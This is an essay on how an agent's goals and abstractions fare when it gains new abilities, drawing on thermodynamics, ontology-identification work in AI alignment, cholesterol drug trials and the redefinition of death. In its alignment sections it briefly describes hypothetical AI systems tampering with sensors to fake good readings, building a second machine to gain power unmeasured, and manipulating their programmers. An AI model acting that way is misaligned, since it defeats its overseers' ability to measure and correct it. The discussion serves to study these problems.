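Robertson and Prunkl discuss two observers, Alice, who can distinguish the two gases, and Bob, who can't, so there is an entropy of mixing for her but not for him. Robertson and Prunkl cite work by Philippe Faist and Renato Renner which shows that a mathematical map can recover Bob's description from Alice's. In the argon case, Alice records how much of each kind is in each half of the tank. Adding the two amounts gives Bob's single figure for argon, but her amounts can't be recovered from his figure.

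For most purposes Alice and Bob can use the same description anyway, because the discovery leaves temperature and pressure as they were. We can check this from the entropy itself. For a uniform mixture, Alice's entropy is Bob's plus a term that depends only on how much there is of each kind:

$$S_{\text{Alice}}(E, V) = S_{\text{Bob}}(E, V) - nR\left[f \ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)\right]$$

Temperature and pressure depend on how the entropy changes with the energy E and the volume V, through 1/T = ∂S/∂E and P/T = ∂S/∂V. The extra term contains neither E nor V, so it drops out of both derivatives. Alice and Bob therefore agree about when a room is warm enough and when a tank is about to burst. If Bob's goal is a room at twenty degrees, Alice can help him reach it without explaining Whifnium to him.

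This is good evidence that some abstractions survive new abilities, and they are the ones Wentworth would pick. But his theory doesn't clearly imply that Bob's description was a good one. Suppose the tank contains a uniform mixture in unknown proportions. Alice can sample one corner and infer the proportions in the opposite corner, even if she already knows the temperature. So the corners aren't independent given temperature alone, and a natural latent for this tank has to include the proportions. The proportions are also conserved and present everywhere in the tank, so they are the sort of information that, according to the telephone theorem, can matter at a distance.

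Bob's summary was therefore incomplete even before the discovery of Whifnium if we describe each corner by the exact kind of every atom in it, but complete if we describe each corner only by what Bob could measure. The definition of a natural latent doesn't tell us which description to start from. An advocate could insist on the full physical one, but then neither Bob nor anyone else at the time could have found the natural summary. The advocate could instead expect agreement only between agents whose instruments detect the same things, which is a much weaker claim.

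### The cost of acting on fine detail

Temperature remains a good abstraction when an agent gains the argon pistons, but it might not for a more powerful agent. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two halves of a tank. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one side heats up and the other cools down without any work being done. Temperature would be a poor guide to what such a being could do. Maxwell concluded that energy seems to dissipate only to beings like us, who can control some forms of it but not others.

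Maxwell thought that only our clumsiness prevents us from acting as the demon does. If he were right, the usefulness of temperature would depend on our technology and might one day end. The usual reply is that the demon must record what it learns about each molecule and eventually erase the record, which produces entropy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit produces at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, this means releasing at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

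That is very little, but it adds up over many molecules. Suppose a demon separates a mixture of one mole of each kind of argon by inspecting the atoms one at a time. It needs one bit for each of the 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms, and clearing the bits takes at least 3.5 kilojoules of work. The separated gases can then provide exactly that much work, so the demon gains no net work.

According to Robertson and Prunkl, Landauer's principle is firmly accepted in parts of physics but rejected by some philosophers. One of these is John Norton, who has criticised several of its proofs for relying on very specific mechanisms. Robertson and Prunkl nevertheless think we have good reason to rule out a demon that could run an engine. Although we can now manipulate single molecules, which Maxwell's contemporaries couldn't, the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed, and nobody expects a device like the demon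 to solve the energy crisis.

David Wallace's *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* (2014) identifies the ability that matters as measuring a system and choosing the next operation based on the result. The paper recovers the results of standard thermodynamics from a fixed list of operations, assuming that the agent lacks this ability. An agent that gains it, as Maxwell's demon does, is no longer covered by the standard theory's assumptions, and the main reason for thinking that it will gain little is the work needed to reset its memory.

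The effort needed to inspect molecules doesn't rule out inspecting them, though. In a tank with only ten molecules, inspecting each one would take almost no effort, and an agent might well prefer to track them individually. Temperature is a safe abstraction in a large tank because the effort grows with the number of molecules.

The energy argument also rules out fewer new abilities than it seems to. If somebody gives Alice the two kinds of argon already separated, she gets her 3.5 kilojoules without inspecting any atoms. She has gained control of two new large-scale variables, the positions of the two special pistons, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for moving them. The new abilities that threaten a good abstraction are therefore more likely to resemble Whifnium than the demon. They will probably come from a material or tool that acts on a vast number of small parts at once,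 according to a difference that nobody had needed to record.

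## The view that a goal can be carried over to a new description

An agent whose coarse model fails can adopt a more detailed one, but its goal is still stated in the old terms. De Blanc thinks the agent can translate the goal by comparing the structure of the two models. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory of agents, also think a goal can usually be carried over to a new description, but they propose other ways to translate it. All three write mainly about new beliefs, so we have to work out what their proposals imply for new actions.

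### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's method works on finite-state models. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world enters a hidden state, and the agent gets an observation that depends only on that state. Each action x has a transition matrix T^x, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state for each current state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

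To translate a utility function from the old model to the new one, de Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ that gives the probability that each new state counts as each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. A second map, which we call ψ, goes from the old states to the new ones.

With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. We can start in a new state, use φ to move to the old model, predict the result of an action there, and return with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict the same observations. Writing 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, we choose the maps that minimise

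$$\sum_x D\left(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\right) + D\left(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\right) + \sum_x D\left(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\right) + D\left(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\right)$$

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over columns. It is zero when two distributions match, and infinite when the second gives no chance to something the first considers possible. This version follows de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula puts both maps around A, which cannot be right because in his own example the matrices have the wrong sizes to be multiplied.

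In that example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

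| New cell | Old cell it counts as | Value under the translated goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should stand in cell 5, at the right end, as most people would expect. This result depends largely on what the agent observes. It sees the right end only in cell 5 of the new model and cell 4 of the old one, so the predictions match only if those two cells correspond.

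A goal about the middle of the corridor translates less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, new cell 4 would be worth 1 and new cell 3 about a half. De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but by his figures the middle cell, new cell 3, returns to itself only 28 percent of the time.

De Blanc suggests that programmers could write a utility function for one model they understand and use his method to translate it into many others before switching the agent on. He calls the method ad hoc and warns that it would take too much computation for large models.

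### Adding a jump

De Blanc's method assumes a fixed set of actions, but his corridor is small enough for us to try adding one. Suppose the agent gains a jump that moves it two cells to the right, or to the wall if that is nearer. In the five-cell model, a jump from cell 1 lands in cell 3, one from cell 2 lands in cell 4, and all others end in cell 5.

The old model has no matrix for jumping. The sum over actions now includes two terms that need this matrix, so we cannot compute the quantity that the maps are supposed to minimise.

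We could leave the jump out of the sum. The map then stays as it was and the goal is still to stand in cell 5, but nothing the agent learns by jumping can improve the translation.

We could also fill in the old matrix by analogy, so that a jump moves the agent two cells to the right in the four-cell corridor too. The old model then predicts that a jump from cell 2 reaches the right end, but in the real corridor it stops one cell short. With de Blanc's map, this one error makes the total mismatch infinite, because the translated prediction gives zero probability to the cell where the agent lands. If we adjust the map step by step to reduce the mismatch, new cell 2 ends up counting as the left end about 40 percent of the time, although the agent can see that it isn't at an end there. Cell 5 is still the only cell that counts as the right end, so this agent's goal survives. But if the agent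 had wanted to avoid the left end, our guess about jumping would have made cell 2 look bad.

A third way is to calculate the old model's jump from the new model by applying ψ, jumping, and mapping back with φ. From old cell 2, this gives a 27 percent chance of reaching the right end. But the old model's prediction about jumping then agrees with the new model's by construction, at least in that direction, much like Sofia's predictions when she decided afterwards what Omar had done.

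In all three versions the agent can only reach cells it could already reach by walking. Suppose instead that the corridor ends in a low wall, which the agent can jump over into a sixth cell. The map has to count this cell as one of the four old ones. If the agent's sensors show the right end there, the observation terms favour counting it as the right end, which makes it worth 1. If they show neither end, those terms favour the middle cells, which are worth nothing. Whether either answer is correct depends on why somebody wanted the agent at the right end. The agent should stay in cell 5 if the purpose was to guard a door beside the wall, but jump if it was to get as far right as possible.

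So when several translations agree about all the earlier cases, de Blanc's method chooses between them by similarity of structure. The result also depends partly on luck, because his program's search found several local optima. At the end of the paper, he suggests a different approach that fits the sixth cell better. In it, the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of the states and must generalise to the rest, but he gives no rule for how to do this.

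### When a concept splinters

Armstrong calls it model splintering when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in the next. His remedy is concept extrapolation, extending the old concept to the new situation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of energy, which isn't exactly the same concept before and after relativity but has a definite continuity.

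New abilities can have the same effect. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, point out that people once defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to measure and coincided with everything else that matters about death. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart without killing the patient. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Most people now define death by the brain, and may have to change the definition again if doctors learn to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues list a change in the agent's own capabilities as one way for a goal to become invalid.

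Armstrong illustrates the general idea with gases. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount in the same way for every gas. The van der Waals equation is more accurate, but it depends on which gas is being described. One situation in the old model, such as a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure, becomes many in the new one: a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

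Suppose a supplier in this example wants to deliver as much gas as possible and measures the amount as PV/RT, using the ideal gas law. For a mole of carbon dioxide in a 25-litre tank at 300 kelvin, this is correct to within half a percent. He then buys a compressor and compresses the mole into one litre. According to the van der Waals equation, PV/RT is now about 0.90, although no gas has escaped. The supplier has to decide whether his goal was to deliver as many molecules as possible or to make PV/RT as high as possible.

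Armstrong accepts a translated goal only if it gives every situation the old model covered the same score as before, at least approximately. In symbols, if q is the function that forgets the new detail, the translated goal R* must satisfy

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every situation e that the old model covered. Counting molecules passes this test for the supplier, and so does PV/RT. Any weighted average of the two passes as well, so there are infinitely many candidates. Armstrong then keeps only the natural ones, by which he means roughly those that are simple to state in the new model's terms. A goal splinters if its natural translations disagree. He treats naturalness and splintering as matters of degree and doesn't define either precisely.

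Preferring simple candidates rules out most of the arbitrary ones, such as "count molecules, except on Tuesdays", but it doesn't settle whether to use molecules or PV/RT, because both are simple.

The order in which an agent gains its abilities can also affect how its goal is extended. Suppose the supplier buys the compressor before he can count molecules. He records only pressure, volume and temperature, so the natural way to extend his goal is to keep using PV/RT. When he later learns to count molecules, he already has a definite goal and sees no ambiguity. If he had gained both abilities at once, he would have had two candidate goals. To avoid this dependence on order, Armstrong recommends comparing each new model directly with the one in which the goal was first stated, not with the models in between.

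Franklin and colleagues claim that all concepts can splinter except those with a mathematical formulation. This is true in a sense, since PV/RT means the same thing in a compressed tank as in an ordinary one. But it doesn't help the supplier. Two formulas used to give the same answer, so he never had to say which one he was using.

They also describe an AI system whose goal is to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. If the system cannot interfere with the sensors, it can lower the readings only by lowering the concentration. Once it learns to interfere with them, it can get perfect readings even as the concentration rises. Here the builders would easily say that they wanted a lower concentration rather than lower readings, but the system may have only the readings to go by.

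Armstrong makes a similar claim about a method for limiting an AI system's effects on the world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from changing how well it could achieve various other goals. In small grid worlds and environments based on Conway's Game of Life, the method produced cautious behaviour that kept options open. Armstrong agrees that the measure tracks the agent's power and side effects in typical situations, but argues that it does not in general. For example, an agent might build a second machine that gains power on its behalf while the agent's own options, the only ones measured, stay the same. He adds that we could equally say that the correlation between power and the measure has failed, while the concept of power remains intact.

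### Rescuing the utility function

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default transfer the value to what it consists of. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist, and despair. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead value the moving particles as they valued warmth, because that is what warmth was all along.

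The default gives a clear answer when there is only one thing to transfer the value to, but Yudkowsky admits that some cases are more complicated. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth, and then discovered that the two are physically different, they would have to decide whether the value carries over to both or whether the discovery should change how they feel about one of them.

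The default also doesn't require people to preserve their mistakes. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory on that belief. They can go back to the feeling about warmth they had before the theory and start again from there, without looking for the most similar fluid in modern physics.

Going back in this way seems useful when an agent gains an ability. People defined death as a stopped heart when nobody could restart one, but they cared about losing a person for good. They can drop the definition and keep the concern. However, Yudkowsky isn't sure which explicit principles people should keep and which to unwind. They could keep every principle that doesn't need much stretching, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or start again from raw intuitions every time, and he finds each of these rules internally consistent.

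He also suggests asking what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it. For new actions, we can ask what you would value if you had always had the ability. This test works well for death, since children who grow up in a world with heart transplants don't think of the patients as having died. It works less well for the lever that moved two causes together. An agent that wanted "the level of W" at 1 because this kept Z at 4 would have chosen the weighted average if it had always been able to set the causes separately. But if it wanted the level for its own sake, we can't work out which average it would have chosen by imagining a different past.

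On this view, the intuitions of someone who hasn't yet settled on a rule therefore determine how a goal extends to a new description. Yudkowsky concedes that consistency can't determine this, because a person who stops caring about warmth altogether is as consistent as one who comes to value moving particles, and neither wants to become the other.

De Blanc proposed a method for small models, but *Ontology identification*, an article on giving an AI system a goal that survives changes in its model of the world, finds no candidate for a general formula that would do what common sense expects. Its example is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. If the machine learns about nuclei, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Only about one carbon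 atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, so the decision makes almost no difference until the machine can produce carbon-14 in bulk.

### The objection from underdetermination

The common difficulty is that nothing in the old goal selects one extension. Let O be the set of detailed states that the agent could bring about, or could find itself in, before it gained the new action. Two goals that agree on every state in O are indistinguishable in everything the agent has done so far. Outside O they can differ as much as we like. While the lever is intact, for example, O contains only states in which W1 and W2 are equal, so the "level" could be any weighted average of the two:

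$$wW_1 + (1-w)W_2$$

Once somebody takes the lever apart, each weight w gives a different goal.

Infinitely many laws about Z also fit past observations, but the agent can test those laws by performing the new action. It cannot, however, find out by experiment whether it should have wanted the ordinary average or the weighted one.

A defender can answer that this objection applies to every concept people learn from examples, since each has endless possible extensions. Yet most people extended "death" in much the same way when surgeons learned to restart hearts, and they could do so because they knew why death mattered to them. The objection is therefore much stronger against an agent that has only a formula than against one that also knows what the formula was for.

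Even people with good access to their own reasons sometimes disagree. *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much to care. If we restate "person" in terms of parts of the brain, the new definition has to include chimpanzees or leave them out, so the apparent translation settles a moral question that the old concept left open. If we could build minds out of parts, we would face many more such questions.

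### Acting on several extensions

One reply is that the agent should accept the ambiguity and act cautiously. Armstrong points out that methods for making AI systems conservative often lack a good signal for when to be conservative, and he suggests using splintering. When all natural extensions of the goal agree, the agent can pursue it as usual. When they diverge, it should look for something acceptable under all of them.

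With the lever in pieces, setting both causes to 1 is acceptable under every weighted average. But the agent could do that before, so by being this cautious it gives up most of what is new about its ability. (Whether an agent should refuse untested actions is a separate question.) The problem is harder when the old solution isn't available. Suppose W1 has jammed at 2, the agent can set only W2, and it considers two candidates for the level it wants to keep at 1: the ordinary average and the weighted average (3W1 + W2)/4.

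| Rule for choosing W2 | W2 | Error in the ordinary average | Error in the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary average | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Use the weighted average | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimise the larger error | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Minimise the sum of the errors | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Minimising the larger error is the cautious rule, and it gives a compromise that satisfies neither candidate exactly. Minimising the sum treats the two as equally likely to be right, and here the weighted average has no effect on the result. The cautious rule's result also depends on which candidates are included. Adding a third, on which only W2 matters, moves it from −2/3 to 0.4. So an agent that uses this rule still needs a way to decide which extensions to include, and nothing in the old goal settles that either.

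Another reply is that the agent should ask whoever set the goal, which is often the best thing to do. The supplier's customers can say whether they want molecules, and the builders of the carbon dioxide system can say that they care about the air. *Ontology identification* raises the worry that the agent may have to reinterpret the instruction to ask, too. If it understands its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains no such atoms, it may not know whom to ask. This worry seems less serious for new abilities than for new theories, since an agent that buys a ladder can still identify its programmers as it did before. But an agent that learns to manipulate its programmers can get whatever answer it likes, and their answers then stop being a reliable guide to what they want, just as the sensor readings stopped being a reliable guide to the air.

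The people who set the goal may also have no answer to give. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't stated in enough detail from cases where they have no preference. Asking more questions helps with the first, but where there is no preference, the answer may depend on how the question is put. Yudkowsky mentions a related difficulty with letting people judge the results in advance. The ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people thought so little of a glorious death in battle.

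The remaining reply is to keep several candidate interpretations of the goal and choose between them later. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a practical version of this for machine learning. The paper is named after a platform game in which the coin is at the right end of every training level. Agents trained on the game tend to run to the right even when the coin is elsewhere, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training. One remedy is to train several models that interpret the reward differently and later choose the most suitable. The paper reports that an algorithm of this kind, called ACE, solved the problem, but ACE is proprietary, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

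The agent can choose later in the coin example because something can still settle the choice, such as a person pointing at the coin. It is less clear what an agent should do in the meantime. *ontology identification* recommends asking about ambiguities. It advises against optimising a weighted mix of the candidates as if one were the true goal and the agent didn't know which. *reward splintering for ai design* allows for cases where several extensions are possible and there is nothing further to learn. For such cases it proposes a conservative mix of them all. The system would check with people at first and continue by itself when they can no longer guide it.

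I think these recommendations suit different cases. If somebody knows what the goal was for, the agent should ask them, because a mix would be less precise than their answer. If nobody knows, the agent has no hidden goal to discover, and choosing a mix means deciding what to want from now on. The agent, or the people responsible for it, should make that decision openly and not describe it as a translation of the old goal.

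## Does a failed abstraction damage the goal or only the plans?

An agent has to extend its goal only if the goal stops giving answers, and a failed abstraction doesn't obviously have that effect. The abstraction map tau assigns a coarse state to every fine state, including states that nobody could bring about until now. A utility function u over coarse states therefore gives each fine state x the score u(tau(x)). An agent that switches to the fine model can still calculate the expected score of any intervention i that the model covers:

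$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[u(\tau(x)) \mid \mathrm{do}(i)\right]$$

The agent has lost only the shortcut of calculating this number in the coarse model. If that is the only loss, new actions damage the agent's plans but not its goal. Rubenstein and colleagues define tau on the whole range of the fine variables, but they don't discuss utilities, so this argument is an inference from their definition.

In the bulb room, suppose light is worth 1 to the occupant, a spare bulb for the hallway is worth 0.2, and a second spare is worth nothing. Before she has a ladder, she can leave the fitting up, for an expected value of 0.875, or take it down, for 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. With the ladder she can also unscrew one bulb, for 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. If she still plans with S, which records only whether at least one bulb is shining, she may treat unscrewing one bulb as equivalent to taking the fitting down. She then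 expects only 0.7 from it and leaves the bulbs where they are. She loses 0.075 in expected value, but she is wrong only about the chance of light. She can correct this with the two-bulb model without changing how much she values anything.

The same holds if she cares about S itself, perhaps because a shining bulb makes burglars think somebody is at home. Unscrewing one bulb doesn't correspond to any intervention in the coarse model, but S is still 0 or 1 in every state of the room, so she can use the two-bulb model to work out exactly how bad the change is.

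The argument works only if tau already has a value in the new states. De Blanc's agent had to construct its map from the new model to the old one, and an agent that has only seen the lever intact can't tell which average of W1 and W2 to use. But if somebody wrote the ordinary average into the goal, the agent has a definite score for every setting, and the only remaining question is whether anyone should want that goal.

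### Where the goal itself can suffer

A new action can lead to a state where tau is undefined. Suppose an agent wants a machine to settle at 5, and then learns a way of switching that keeps the machine from ever settling. The goal doesn't define a score for this outcome. The agent could score it by its long-run average, or count any failure to settle as worthless, but either rule adds something to the goal.

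Gaps like this are probably rare in goals stated as formulas, since a formula such as an average can be calculated for any list of numbers. They are more common in goals stated in words. For example, "mother" had one clear meaning in nearly every case until in vitro fertilisation allowed a woman to give birth to another woman's genetic child.

Some goals are about causal facts, which a score for each state cannot capture. Suppose the owner of a workshop wants her apprentice to control the output Z of the machine with the lever, where Z is 3W1 + W2. Moving the lever up by one unit raises Z by 4, and nobody else can affect Z. Then a colleague learns to set W2 separately, but never does. Every variable always has the value it would have had anyway, so any utility over states gives the same score. But the apprentice's control is weaker, because the colleague could now override part of her effect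 on Z.

The owner might instead want the average of W1 and W2 to have a strong effect on Z. Once W1 and W2 can differ, each state still has an average, but "the effect of the average on Z" no longer has a single value, so her goal is no longer well defined. She could restate it in fine-grained terms, for example as the effect of the apprentice's own movements. She would then have to decide something she never had to while the lever was intact: whether control means that these movements make a difference or that nobody else can interfere.

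A goal can also remain defined but no longer serve its purpose. An agent may want the average at 1 because this used to keep Z at 4. Once it can change the causes separately, it can hold the average at exactly 1 while Z moves away from 4.

One could object that Z was then the real goal, and keeping the average at 1 was only a plan for reaching it. This is right for an agent that knows why it had the target. An agent that has only the target cannot correct it by switching to Z, and by its own standard nothing has gone wrong. So whether the failed abstraction damages the goal depends partly on how much the agent still knows about why it had the target.

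### HDL cholesterol as a treatment target

Cholesterol research provides a test of this last possibility. Researchers who relied on total cholesterol were misled, and the remedy was to consider LDL and HDL separately, as Rubenstein and colleagues recommend. In the corrected model, HDL protects the heart, so raising it without changing LDL should prevent heart disease.

There was some reason to expect this, because people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer coronary events in observational studies, as *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, the design paper for one of the trials, notes. But treatments that raised HDL had a poor record. Fibrates raised it by 5 to 10 percent, with mixed results. Niacin raised it by 14 to 20 percent, but adding it to a statin (a drug that lowers LDL) did not reduce cardiovascular risk and caused serious side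 effects.

Drugs called CETP inhibitors allowed doctors to raise HDL much further. CETP, or cholesteryl ester transfer protein, helps exchange fats between HDL particles and the particles that contribute to clogged arteries. Blocking it leaves more cholesterol in HDL and usually less in LDL. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* combines 15 randomised trials of four such drugs, with 79,961 participants. The table gives the paper's estimates of the changes in cholesterol, along with the result of each drug's main trial on cardiovascular events.

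| Drug | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Result of the main trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +52% | −20% | More deaths, stopped early |
| Dalcetrapib | +29% | −1% | No benefit, stopped early |
| Evacetrapib | +132% | −37% | No significant benefit |
| Anacetrapib | +130% | −38% | Fewer major coronary events |

The torcetrapib trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk and compared torcetrapib plus a statin with the statin alone. According to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, HDL rose by 72.1 percent and LDL fell by 24.9 percent in the torcetrapib group. Yet 49 patients in that group died of cardiovascular causes and 40 of other causes, compared with 35 and 20 in the group on the statin alone.

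The anacetrapib trial, REVEAL, was twice as large, with 30,449 patients who already had cardiovascular disease and were taking a statin. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* reports that, over a median of 4.1 years, significantly fewer patients on anacetrapib had a major coronary event, defined as a coronary death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

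### Why raising HDL mostly failed

The deaths on torcetrapib have an explanation that doesn't involve HDL. Researchers later found that the drug raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports that the hormonal effect doesn't come from blocking CETP, and *Obicetrapib*, a review of the drug class, reports that later drugs in the class did not share these effects. In Woodward's terms, torcetrapib was not a proper intervention on HDL because it also affected patients by other routes, so its failure is weak evidence about what HDL does.

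Dalcetrapib is a much better test, because it left LDL almost unchanged. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that HDL rose by 31 to 40 percent in the drug's main trial, with no cardiovascular benefit. If HDL level protects the heart, this trial should have had a good chance of showing it. *Residual macrovascular risk in 2013* suggests one possible reason it didn't. The patients had recently had an acute coronary event, and among those on placebo, starting HDL was unrelated to later risk. Raising HDL might still help other people.

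The successful drug is also little evidence that raising HDL helps. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the benefit of CETP inhibition to lower levels of apolipoprotein B, a protein on LDL and similar particles. A rough calculation supports this. Patients in REVEAL began with an average LDL of 61 mg/dL, and a fall of 38 percent is about 23 mg/dL. In earlier trials, lowering LDL by 40 mg/dL for four to five years prevented about a fifth of coronary events. At the same rate, a fall of 23 mg/dL should prevent a little over a tenth, so the trial should have shown some benefit even if raising HDL had no effect.

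Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL for two years without producing a clear benefit. This result is harder to explain, since the drug changed HDL and LDL about as much as anacetrapib did. Evacetrapib's main trial may have been too short for lower LDL to make a visible difference, as the median follow-up was 26 months, against 49 for REVEAL.

Some evidence favours HDL. In ILLUSTRATE, a torcetrapib trial with 910 patients that measured deposits in the arteries by ultrasound, the deposits shrank more in the quarter of patients whose HDL rose most. But the patients as a whole had no benefit, and those who respond strongly to a drug may differ from the rest in other ways.

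Genetics provides a test without drugs. Some people inherit, more or less at random, variants that raise HDL and have little effect on LDL. If HDL level protects against heart disease, these people should have fewer heart attacks than others. Geneticists have used such comparisons to argue that HDL level is a marker of other things that protect people and not itself a cause. This fits the dalcetrapib result well but isn't conclusive, because each variant raises HDL in its own way, and another way of raising it might still help. Obicetrapib, whose main outcome trial was due to finish in 2026, may not settle the matter, because any benefit could again come from lower LDL.

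### What happened to the goal

Suppose an agent's goal is to raise patients' HDL. It would rank evacetrapib and anacetrapib first, then torcetrapib, then dalcetrapib, and a placebo last. Patients who want to avoid heart attacks and stay alive would put anacetrapib first and torcetrapib below the placebo. The HDL goal is still well defined, but an agent pursuing it would choose torcetrapib, a drug that killed people, over a placebo.

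But doctors and patients almost always wanted high HDL as a means to fewer heart attacks and longer lives, and the trials measured both outcomes. When the drugs failed, researchers could conclude that HDL was a poor target without giving up those goals. This is good evidence that a failed abstraction can damage the plans without damaging the goal, at least when people remember what the target was for and can measure that directly.

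Rubenstein and colleagues describe total cholesterol as the result of an invalid transformation. The papers on CETP inhibitors don't describe HDL that way, so applying the idea to HDL is an interpretation. It fits best if some ways of raising HDL help and others don't, because HDL level is then a summary that hides a difference between them, as total cholesterol was. If HDL level was never a cause, the model that used it was accurate only for predicting risk when nobody intervened. It would then be simpler to say that people mistook a correlation for a cause than that an abstraction failed when doctors gained new drugs.

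### Death after the ventilator

The definition of death is a harder test because people care about whether someone is alive for its own sake. For most of history, they had no need to distinguish the death of the body from the death of the brain. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that without technology, failure of either the brain or the circulation inevitably leads to failure of the other. The mechanical ventilator broke this connection because it could keep oxygen in the blood, and so keep the heart beating, in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working.

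*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a report by an ad hoc committee of Harvard Medical School, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The committee observed that a stopped heart had once been a "sufficiently accurate" sign of death because the brain would die within minutes, but modern resuscitation had made that sign unreliable. It wanted doctors to check for a complete lack of response, movement, breathing and reflexes, ideally confirmed by a flat recording of brain activity, and to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. Doctors also had to rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs as causes.

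Clinton and the committee both describe how a new ability separated two things that had always gone together, but neither uses the language of causal abstraction. The comparison with the lever is an interpretation, though a fairly close one. As long as heart and brain failed together, several definitions of "alive" gave the same result for almost everybody, but the ventilator produced patients for whom the results differed.

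| Condition of the patient | Traditional heart-and-lung standard | Whole-brain standard | Higher-brain standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation and brain both working | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Circulation and brain both lost for good | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Circulation maintained by a ventilator, whole brain lost | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Breathing unaided, capacity for consciousness lost | Alive | Alive | Dead |

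The philosopher Robert Veatch defended the higher-brain standard because he thought consciousness was essential to being a person. Most of his colleagues thought this went too far. Clinton recounts that another philosopher, Richard Roelofs, replied that nobody doubts a frog can survive losing its brain tissue, and it is hard to see why humans should be different. At the other extreme, the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued in 1979 that loss of function never proves the brain cannot recover, so a patient is brain dead only if the whole brain has been destroyed.

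The traditional definition already gave tau a value for the new patients, and the Harvard committee wanted to change it. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered the case of a husband who died at the scene of a car accident and his wife, who died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that they had died at the same moment, because both had lost the power to will. The court dismissed the claim, holding that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. The committee discussed this case and still recommended new criteria.

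### Was it the same value?

The committee's stated reasons were mostly practical. Patients in irreversible coma were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. The committee advised doctors to declare death before turning off the respirator, because this gave them more legal protection. Clinton points out that there was then no accepted way to take a living patient in a coma off life support. In the United States, a court established a relative's right to make that choice only in 1976.

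In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 because the court accepted that Tucker was already dead by the new neurological criteria.

All this makes the change look like a new choice. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog says that the committee was confident it could identify patients who would never wake up, but it mentioned a new definition of death only in the subtitle of its report. A correct prediction that someone will never wake up doesn't by itself imply that the person is dead.

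Defenders of the new standard reply that only the test for death changed. Henry Beecher, who chaired the Harvard committee, distinguished the definition of death, which he left to philosophers and theologians, from the criteria that doctors use. A presidential commission made a similar argument in 1981, using a metaphor that *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2009) retells. Doctors checking whether a patient is alive are like people looking through a window to see if anyone is in a room. A ventilator is like a curtain over that window, so they have to look for the same person through a second window, the brain.

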